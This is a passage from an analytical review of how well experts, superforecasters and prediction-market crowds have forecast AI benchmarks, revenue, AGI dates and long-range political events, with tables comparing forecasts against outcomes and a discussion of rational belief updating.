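The average is 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. The Olympiad result should probably not count towards these averages. Participants forecast the year AI would win gold, so only a win could have settled the question by 2025. Without the Olympiad result, the averages are 12.2% and 30%, which are still low.

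The experts led on these AI questions but were not more accurate overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was probably somewhat better than the no-change rule but didn't beat the trend rule.

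The success of the no-change rule is weak evidence about AI progress, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that hardly moved. A forecast of no change on MATH in 2022 would have been far too low.

The participants overestimated progress in two technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air each year was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

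### Olympiad gold on Metaculus

Like the superforecasters, Metaculus forecasters expected a long wait for Olympiad gold. After Minerva's release in mid-2022, a Metaculus forecast moved from about ten years away to about seven, which still meant 2029.

By the end of 2024, the crowd expected AI to reach gold level at the Olympiad much sooner than it had before. The median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, with 15 forecasters. In March 2025, the median was December 2025, with 21 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to September 2026. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, just inside the early end of that range.

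However, the question required a publicly available model, so a medal for a company's internal system would not have settled it. A forecaster who expected a gold medal in July but a public release in December could have given the same median. The range is therefore only rough evidence that the crowd foresaw the result, though it was clearly much closer than the 2022 forecasts.

### Year-ahead forecasts for 2025

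The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers. They were also unusually bullish, since half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

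| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

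OpenAI's o3 model soon beat the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, reaching 71.7% and 24%, so a forecaster who knew about o3 had an easier task than the table suggests. Even so, the forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was badly wrong.

Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would show their models could be dangerous. The forecast therefore depended on what companies would publish as well as on what their models could do.

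People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than other forecasters. Knowing when someone expected transformative AI to arrive was therefore little help in choosing whose one-year forecast to trust.

In early 2025, a smaller crowd of only 15 people forecast too high a score on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their median was 65.7%, with the middle half between 52% and 78.5%, and the result was below that range. They may have expected another jump like the one from 2% to 24%. The last Metaculus estimate, with 22 forecasters, was 42.4%, which was close to the result.

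### LEAP forecasts that AI has already passed

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's experts were more cautious about FrontierMath than the AI Digest's readers had been about half a year earlier, perhaps partly because LEAP's organisers gave them a lower starting point. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that panelists saw a best score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests.

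LEAP later asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, and about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time the task would take a skilled person. LEAP used a success rate of 80%. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with what has happened since.

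| Forecast | Survey | Median expert | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
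| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The 94% and 53% come from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes about AI and is on the LEAP panel.

Only one of these six forecasts, the FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025, had reached its deadline by November 2026, and it missed by a modest amount. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 23.3% and 41.3%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Later scores were much further above the forecasts. By September 2026 the best score had passed 93%, the median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030. The public had expected 50% by 2030.

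The LiveCodeBench Pro figures come from a very small test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A forecaster commented that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. Before that, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time, and luck can raise the record further because it is the highest score of any model.

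Luck is a poor explanation for the 53% score, though. If the set still had 15 problems, 53% means eight were solved, and the same model would solve that many only about 0.4% of the time.

The longest time horizon doubled while the survey was open. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year and close to the superforecasters' 3.5 hours. People who answered in April might have given a much higher figure two weeks later. Todd forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track.

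*Hurtling through 2026* reports that its author's January forecast for METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate already looked too low by early March. It also revisits a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author first thought AI had plainly proved this wrong, but found on review that the case was more ambiguous.

### A Millennium problem decades early

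OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was the biggest surprise for forecasters. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematics problem like those on the Millennium list, and the median answer was about 2054.

LEAP's experts expected it sooner, with a median forecast in 2025 of a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives their figure for 2030 as 20%. If that 20% was spread evenly over the period, they gave it about a 4% chance by September 2026.

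Even shortly before the proof, forecasters thought it unlikely. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

The forecasters had some warning. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited this remark, while those with low forecasts tended to ignore it or dismiss it as company talk. One panelist with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

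DeepMind's remark was a good clue about the problem and the timing, although OpenAI reached the result first. But companies make many such remarks, and a forecaster who believed all of them would often be wrong. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen months.

One 5% forecast for something that then happens doesn't prove that a crowd forecasts badly, or that crowds underestimate progress in mathematics at every range. FrontierMath has a companion list of unsolved problems, and Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* concerned the total on May 1, 2026. The 118 forecasters gave 29.3% to two problems and 8.1% to more than two, which left about 63% for one or none, the correct outcome.

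### Jobs, revenue and everyday use

Forecasts about the economy look more accurate than those about benchmarks. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and that none has appeared. This forecast was easy in one respect, since a prediction of little change in national statistics is usually correct. But anyone who had reasoned directly from benchmark scores might have expected a much larger effect.

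The forecasts of AI use at work are harder to judge. Most LEAP participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so they were again too low, but they may have overestimated growth. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a figure of 2% for November 2024, and a later version of the research behind it gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If 5.7% is on the same scale, use grew by about 40% from that midpoint, whereas the panelists had expected it to double.

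An outdated starting figure also lowered forecasts of revenue. The AI Digest's readers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but part of this dated from August 2024. Epoch AI put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If readers had expected the same growth from Epoch AI's figure, their forecast would have been about $22 billion, which would have reduced the error by about 40%.

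Revenue has since exceeded other forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress published by a group of forecasters in 2025, the largest AI company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion. Todd also cites an estimate that events overall had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so the scenario was somewhat too fast overall, even though its revenue figure was much too low.

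The AI Digest's readers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also forecast whether OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models would rise in 2025, giving a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Forecasts for a fourth category, persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped it.

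Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI has progressed much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. According to Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, estimates of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as the tasks that AI could handle inside the company. For Google the ratio was 41. LEAP asked only about METR's tests, so these ratios don't make its forecasts less accurate, but they are evidence against reading a forecast of a 6-hour horizon as a forecast that AI will do most 6-hour jobs.

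Politics and culture may be harder to forecast than technical progress. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, including the rise of chatbots and agents, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. This is only one forecaster's record, though, and people look back at this scenario because so much of it came true.

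### Do forecasters systematically underestimate AI?

Scott Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, and writes that top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. But he also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. The record since 2021 contains some evidence for both views.

One reason for doubt is that forecasts of record scores, like forecasts of dates, can be shown early to have underestimated progress, but not to have overestimated it. AI's score of 94% on FrontierMath shows that the forecast of 75% for 2030 was too low, but if the record had stayed at 41%, it would still be too early to say that 75% was too high. The same applies to the forecasts of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

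The pattern of underestimation is weaker among forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but too high for SWE-bench Verified, public concern and, on Metaculus in early 2025, FrontierMath. The AI Digest's readers were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. The underestimates were still larger than the overestimates, but adding 20 points to every benchmark forecast would have made most of them less accurate.

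The XPT misses may also amount to a single surprise, because better language models raise scores on all such tests. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one advance caused all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the range is from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 12, and an event with a 1 in 12 chance would not prove bias.

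A single surprise can't explain all the misses, however, because they came years apart. Forecasters knew about Minerva in 2022, and they knew about the Olympiad medals when they made predictions about LiveCodeBench Pro for LEAP in late 2025. Each new survey started from current or nearly current scores, yet several results were again far above the median forecast. Misses repeated over several years are better evidence of a lasting bias than many questions from one year. The pattern doesn't hold for every crowd, since Metaculus users did well on MATH and MMLU in the year after Minerva.

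Forecasts were probably too low partly because forecasters misunderstood how benchmark scores grow. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near 100%. In one simple version, steady progress doubles the odds of solving a typical problem each year, so a score that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who sees the first gain of two points and expects two more each year would predict 12% in the fifth year, when the score is 40%. Todd admits making this mistake and not seeing that moving from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as moving from 10% to 20%.

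FrontierMath scores show how much an extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. The table extends these two scores along a straight line and along an S-curve, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant percentage each month.

| Date | Straight line | S-curve | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 37% | 54% | 40.7% |
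| September 2026 | 55% | 92% | 94% |

The S-curve was almost exactly right for September 2026. In December 2025, however, the straight line looked better, and its forecast for September 2026 was nearly 40 points too low. The S-curve's forecast also depends on which two scores it is based on. With the scores of 19% from April 2025 and 40.7% from December, it gives only about 67% for September 2026.

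LEAP's panelists knew about S-curves, but they disagreed about where on the curve AI was. One expected progress to speed up as scores approached 50%. Others thought the fastest progress was already over. An S-curve that ends near 100% is steepest in the middle, and scores were only at 19%, so these panelists may have expected scores to level off well below 100%. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever be good at advanced mathematics.

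The median expert expected progress on FrontierMath to slow down. The best score rose by about 1.8 points a month from June 2024 to April 2025. Continuing at that pace would have given 34% by the end of 2025 and 77% by the end of 2027, but the median forecasts were 31% and 55%. Todd describes being similarly cautious in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

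That kind of caution is sensible in most fields, where unusually fast growth tends to slow down. More caution would have improved the XPT participants' forecasts on climate technology. Superforecasters earned their titles on political and economic questions, and habits from those questions may explain why they gave AI progress lower odds than the experts did in 2022. But by spring 2026, their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour tasks on METR's test at an 80% success rate was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

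There is a good case for raising a crowd's forecast for a benchmark if it implies slower progress than the recent trend and scores are still well below the maximum. The evidence doesn't justify the same change for forecasts of employment, public opinion or AI's use at work. Forecasts for the end of 2027 will provide a fairer test because they can turn out too high as well as too low. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by then, and the median superforecaster expects 2%.

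## Whether accuracy falls as the outcome gets further away

People who plan around AI often want forecasts for ten or more years ahead, but most AI forecasts with known outcomes were made a year or less in advance. If accuracy falls quickly the further ahead people forecast, a good record on short-range forecasts is a poor guide to how accurate long-range ones will be.

### Metaculus scores by time before resolution

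In 2023 Grilo used Metaculus's track record page to compare the accuracy of forecasts at different times before resolution. The table gives average Brier scores, with the number of questions in brackets. The AI columns cover only questions in Metaculus's "Artificial intelligence" category.

| Time before resolution | Community prediction, all subjects | Community prediction, AI | Metaculus prediction, AI |
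|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) | 0.007 |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | – | – |

The community prediction on AI questions scored worse the further away the outcome was, and a year ahead it was no better than answering 50% every time. Distance may not be the cause, because each row covers different questions. A question that opened three months before it resolved has a score for one month but none for six months, so the lower rows include only long-running questions.

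The crowd could have produced the same AI scores even if its accuracy didn't depend on how far away the outcome was. Suppose the 13 long-running questions were harder, and the crowd scored 0.254 on them both a year ahead and a month ahead. An average of 0.181 on the other 27 questions would then bring the overall score at one month to 0.205.

The changing mix of questions can also hide a decline in accuracy. Long-running questions on Metaculus resolve Yes less often, which makes a good (low) score easier to get. This may be why the crowd did better at three years than at one year across all subjects.

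Thirteen questions are too few to support much of a conclusion. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, as assumed earlier, the 95% range around 0.254 runs from about 0.15 to 0.36, even if the questions are independent. The forecasts could therefore be almost as good as those on other subjects, or much worse than forecasting 50% on every question. A single outcome could also reverse the trend. If one of the 13 was a 90% forecast that turned out wrong, the opposite outcome would have cut the average to 0.19, which is better than the score at one month.

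The Metaculus prediction is another reason for caution, because on the same AI questions it did better a year ahead than a month ahead. It combined the same people's forecasts as the community prediction. On the one question with a score at three years, the community prediction gave about 46% to what happened and the Metaculus prediction gave about 92%. Extremising alone would have pushed 46% lower, so the difference must have come mainly from weighting forecasters by past performance, but this is only one question.

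The rise from 0.112 to 0.145 across all subjects is too large to be due to chance, but the mix of questions could explain it. A fair test would score forecasts on the same questions at each distance from the outcome. Prieto compared questions with different horizons in the AI tournament and found no sign that forecasts were less accurate on those with longer horizons.

### Forecasts of five years or more on PredictionBook

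In a separate study for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Charles Dillon examined how accuracy varies with how far ahead forecasts are made. The study covers forecasts on all subjects. Most of the data came from PredictionBook, a hobbyists' site where users recorded probabilities and anyone could judge the outcome. Dillon collected 47,548 predictions from the site, including 1,369 about outcomes more than five years away.

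| Horizon | Brier score | Score expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column gives the score that the same probabilities would earn on average if they were perfectly calibrated. Scores improved as the outcome got further away, but so did the expected scores, and the gap between them stayed at 0.022 to 0.024. People had made more confident forecasts on the long-range questions, mostly that something wouldn't happen, and they were usually right. Dillon suggests the explanation is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group can reverse when the groups are pooled. Later forecasts on any one question tend to be more accurate, but the questions with long horizons may be easier.

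Dillon studied 798 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus and found a small change in the other direction. The community prediction scored 0.151 at ranges under a year and 0.167 to 0.169 at longer ranges.

On both sites, forecasters overestimated how often events would happen, and they overestimated more when the outcome was further away. Dillon fitted a correction for each time horizon, using forecasts from PredictionBook users with at least 25 predictions. The corrections lowered an 80% forecast to 74% at horizons under a year and to 58% at horizons over five years. But they also turned a five-year forecast of 10% into a negative number, and at the longer horizons they didn't work well on the half of the data that Dillon had held back. Dillon offers them only as a rough indication of the direction of the error.

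One possible cause is that people are reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years in which to happen. Another is that Dillon measured duration from the forecast to the resolution rather than to the deadline. Suppose a crowd correctly gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within six years. About eight happen each year, and each resolves when it happens. The row for "over five years" then contains the eight events from the sixth year and the 50 that never happened, so only 14% of the events in that row happened, although every forecast was right. Grilo's table has the same weakness. Sorting forecasts by the time left until the deadline would avoid it.

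People who made more predictions on PredictionBook were more accurate. Those who made only one scored 0.245 on average (lower is better), and those who made more than 100 scored 0.153. Practice may not be the reason, because the frequent users scored 0.153 on their first 50 predictions and 0.156 on their last 50. But other people also did worse on the later questions, so the frequent users may have improved while facing harder ones. On forecasts of more than a year, every group, including the most experienced, overestimated how many events would happen.

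### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Researchers could learn about accuracy over long horizons sooner by grading forecasts made decades ago. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little worth learning from.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on if "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but researchers found two sources for the actual figure that disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

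Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser usually found no baseline for judging how easy the forecasts were. He often found no plan to check them either, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

Forecasts on Metaculus avoid most of these problems, but if developers abandon a benchmark, a question about it can be as hard to grade as the population forecast.

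The forecasting tournaments of the 2010s don't provide much evidence about long-range accuracy either. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. An earlier study by Philip Tetlock included longer-range forecasts, and people sometimes cite it as evidence that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. According to Muehlhauser, accuracy in that study declined towards chance, but by less than this claim suggests.

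### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Some of the forecasts Tetlock had collected could not be graded until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them at 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997, 34 people judged a similar list, along with 40 possible border changes or secessions.

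The table gives average Brier scores for individual forecasters. The no-change rule assigns 0% to every question. The base-rate rule assigns every question the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Subject and horizon | Changes that happened | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base-rate rule | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
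| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Errors grew with distance in every column, and they grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear status. Part of the growth occurs because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for any method. On borders, forecasters' error was about 40% lower than the no-change rule's at five years and 35% lower at 25 years, so their advantage over that rule shrank very little. Their advantage over the base-rate rule shrank from about a third to about an eighth.

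The nuclear specialists did best. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and 9% to the others. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea did so. Two of the three were on both lists, and Pakistan's 1998 tests count towards the 1997 forecasts at all three horizons. The specialists' success over 25 years therefore comes partly from the same event as their success over one year.

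Combining forecasts helped most at 25 years, which is the most encouraging result for crowd forecasts. At that range, a plain average did slightly better than a more complex method that assumes people hold different pieces of information. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreement between forecasters about events that far away is mostly noise, which averaging removes.

The researchers deliberately chose subjects that gave forecasters a fair chance. Fewer than a quarter of the cases could change in 25 years, and the causes of change were at least partly known. A country needs a weapons programme before it can test a bomb, which takes years and attracts attention. In 1997, one forecaster singled out South Asia and North Korea, expecting nationalism there to outweigh sanctions. Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting border changes, and the researchers suggest that the conditions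 for building a bomb are much better understood than those for a secession.

AI milestones share few of these features. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in about two years, and a forecaster who expects no change would do badly on questions like that. A new training method can matter more than anything visible from outside a company, and a milestone such as AGI has no similar past cases to provide a base rate. The AI questions that share the most features are probably those about physical or diplomatic obstacles, such as whether another country will manufacture the most advanced chips, because a factory takes years to build and outsiders can watch its progress. The evidence from 1988 and 1997 therefore supports some trust in 25-year forecasts on such questions, but hardly any in a forecast of the date of AGI.

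### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to trust

Few long-range AI forecasts have resolved, so a reader might rely on people who have done well at short range. Dillon thinks this is partly unavoidable, because a person can learn from only a few rounds of ten-year forecasts in a lifetime. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending track-record methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

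Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on who makes them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median XPT expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%.

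Once 38 of the XPT's questions had outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants who had been more accurate on them gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy was almost no help in deciding which side of the disagreement over those risks to take.

With only 38 questions, the study measured skill poorly and could have missed a link between skill and opinions about risk. If lasting skill explained only a fifth of the differences in people's scores and luck explained the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.13. A correlation among 169 people needs to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss the link more often than not. The questions also ranged from hydrogen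 prices to bioweapons, so the scores are an even weaker measure of skill at forecasting AI.

It also doesn't show that short-run skill is useless at long range. Nobody can yet score an estimate for 2100, so the institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run opinions. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what the better short-run forecasters believe, and they could all be wrong.

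Tetlock and colleagues had the same difficulty with nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. Yet the two groups gave almost the same chance for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing who had been more accurate didn't change the long-range estimate. The ranking would also have reversed if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, because the specialists had thought it less likely.

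### The longest AI forecasts with scores

Published scores for groups of AI crowd forecasts appear to extend only about three years ahead. The XPT participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Only four of the AI outcomes have published probabilities. The three-year row of Grilo's table adds one Metaculus question, for a total of five. Hypermind's forecasts for June 2025 were made almost four years ahead, but Steinhardt's published comparisons stop at 2023.

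The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, roughly eight years after the forecasts were made. The questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and software's share of the US economy. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to compare the same people's accuracy at short and medium range. That would be much better evidence on whether forecasting skill holds at longer range than those people's opinions about 2100.

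Some of the questions will show a clear difference between forecasters only if something surprising happens. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he doesn't, both groups will have nearly perfect Brier scores (0.0001 and 0.0081). If he does, both will score badly, but the superforecasters' penalty on the log score will be almost twice as large (4.6 against 2.4).

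## Testing a forecast before the outcome is known

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040, but the forecast will change many times before then. Those changes can show whether forecasters use new information well. Someone who expects to give an event a 60% chance next month has no good reason to give it 40% today. A sound probability can go up or down, but the possible changes, weighted by how likely they are, should average zero. If outsiders can predict the average change in a crowd's forecast, the crowd is ignoring available information.

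### AGI dates since 2020

The table gives median forecast dates for Metaculus's two AGI questions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020, and the harder one opened that August.

| When the crowd made the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 (early in the year) | 2032 (August) |
| October 2021 | – | 2047 |
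| Mid-2022 | – | Mid-2057 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Around early 2025 | February 2027 | April 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Around spring 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Around July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Late 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the harder question's median moved about 25 years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The weaker question's median had also moved about 25 years since early 2020, according to a Lifeboat Foundation (2023) repost of that article. But the harder question's median also moved 25 years later before it came back, and both medians moved later during 2025.

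For the harder question, Metaculus showed June 2033 in late October 2025, a few months earlier than the date it had shown two weeks before. A February 2026 copy on the Longterm Wiki shows April 2033, and by late 2026 Metaculus showed April 2030. Counting the October figures separately, the forecast had moved earlier five times in a row.

A run of forecast changes in the same direction suggests that the crowd under-reacts to news. If a piece of news justifies moving a forecast by ten points and the crowd moves it only four, the crowd will have to move it in the same direction again later. Metaculus's formula can also cause this delay, because the median doesn't fully respond to news until enough people have updated their forecasts.

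But even a crowd that responds perfectly to news can move its forecast in the same direction many times in a row. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether AI progress is fast or slow. Each quarter's news favours the fast view 70% of the time if progress is fast, and 30% of the time if it is slow. If progress is fast, the crowd will move towards the fast view five times in a row about 17% of the time. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance is 8.5%, compared with 3% for five heads in a row from a fair coin. Other AI forecasts that depend on the same trend would show the same run, so they add little evidence.

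The five moves are also weak evidence because the run starts at the latest date the crowd had forecast since 2023, and anyone can find a run by choosing the starting point afterwards. Between October 2025 and spring 2026, the weaker question's median moved later by ten months, while the harder question's median moved earlier.

### Dates that move later by themselves

The median of a "when" question moves later as time passes without the event, even if forecasters learn nothing else. In the earlier example of the AI-translated novel, the crowd gave a 30% chance that it would reach the longlist before 2030, 50% before 2032 and 80% before 2040. If the novel hasn't reached the longlist by January 2030, the first 30% is ruled out. The new median is the date that splits the remaining 70% in half, which is the date by which the crowd originally gave a 65% chance. If the probability between 2032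 and 2040 is evenly spread, that date is January 2036, four years later than the old median.

The Metaculus crowd became more optimistic about the harder question between around early 2025 and late 2026, even though its median barely moved, from April 4, 2030 to April 15, 2030. The earlier forecast gave a 25% chance that the system would appear before October 10, 2026, and a 75% chance that it would appear before April 2038. When the system had not appeared by late 2026, the median should have moved to around 2034 if there was no other news. The crowd's actual median was about four years earlier.

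A median can exaggerate a change of opinion. Suppose a crowd puts 41% of its probability before 2032, 9% between 2032 and 2057, and 50% later, so its median is 2057. If the crowd moves nine points from the last period to the first, the median becomes 2032. It is therefore better to track the probability that the event will happen before a fixed date.

### How much a probability should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a test that doesn't require judging what any piece of news meant. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

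The proof is short. Let *p* be today's probability and *p′* tomorrow's. If *p′* equals *p* on average, the expected squared change is

E[(*p′* − *p*)²] = E[*p′*²] − *p*²

The expected reduction in uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*p′*(1 − *p′*)] = E[*p′*²] − *p*²

If a forecaster updates rationally, the expected movement of the forecast, measured as the sum of its squared changes, equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over the life of a question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast.

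In their example, a forecast that two coin tosses will both come up heads starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

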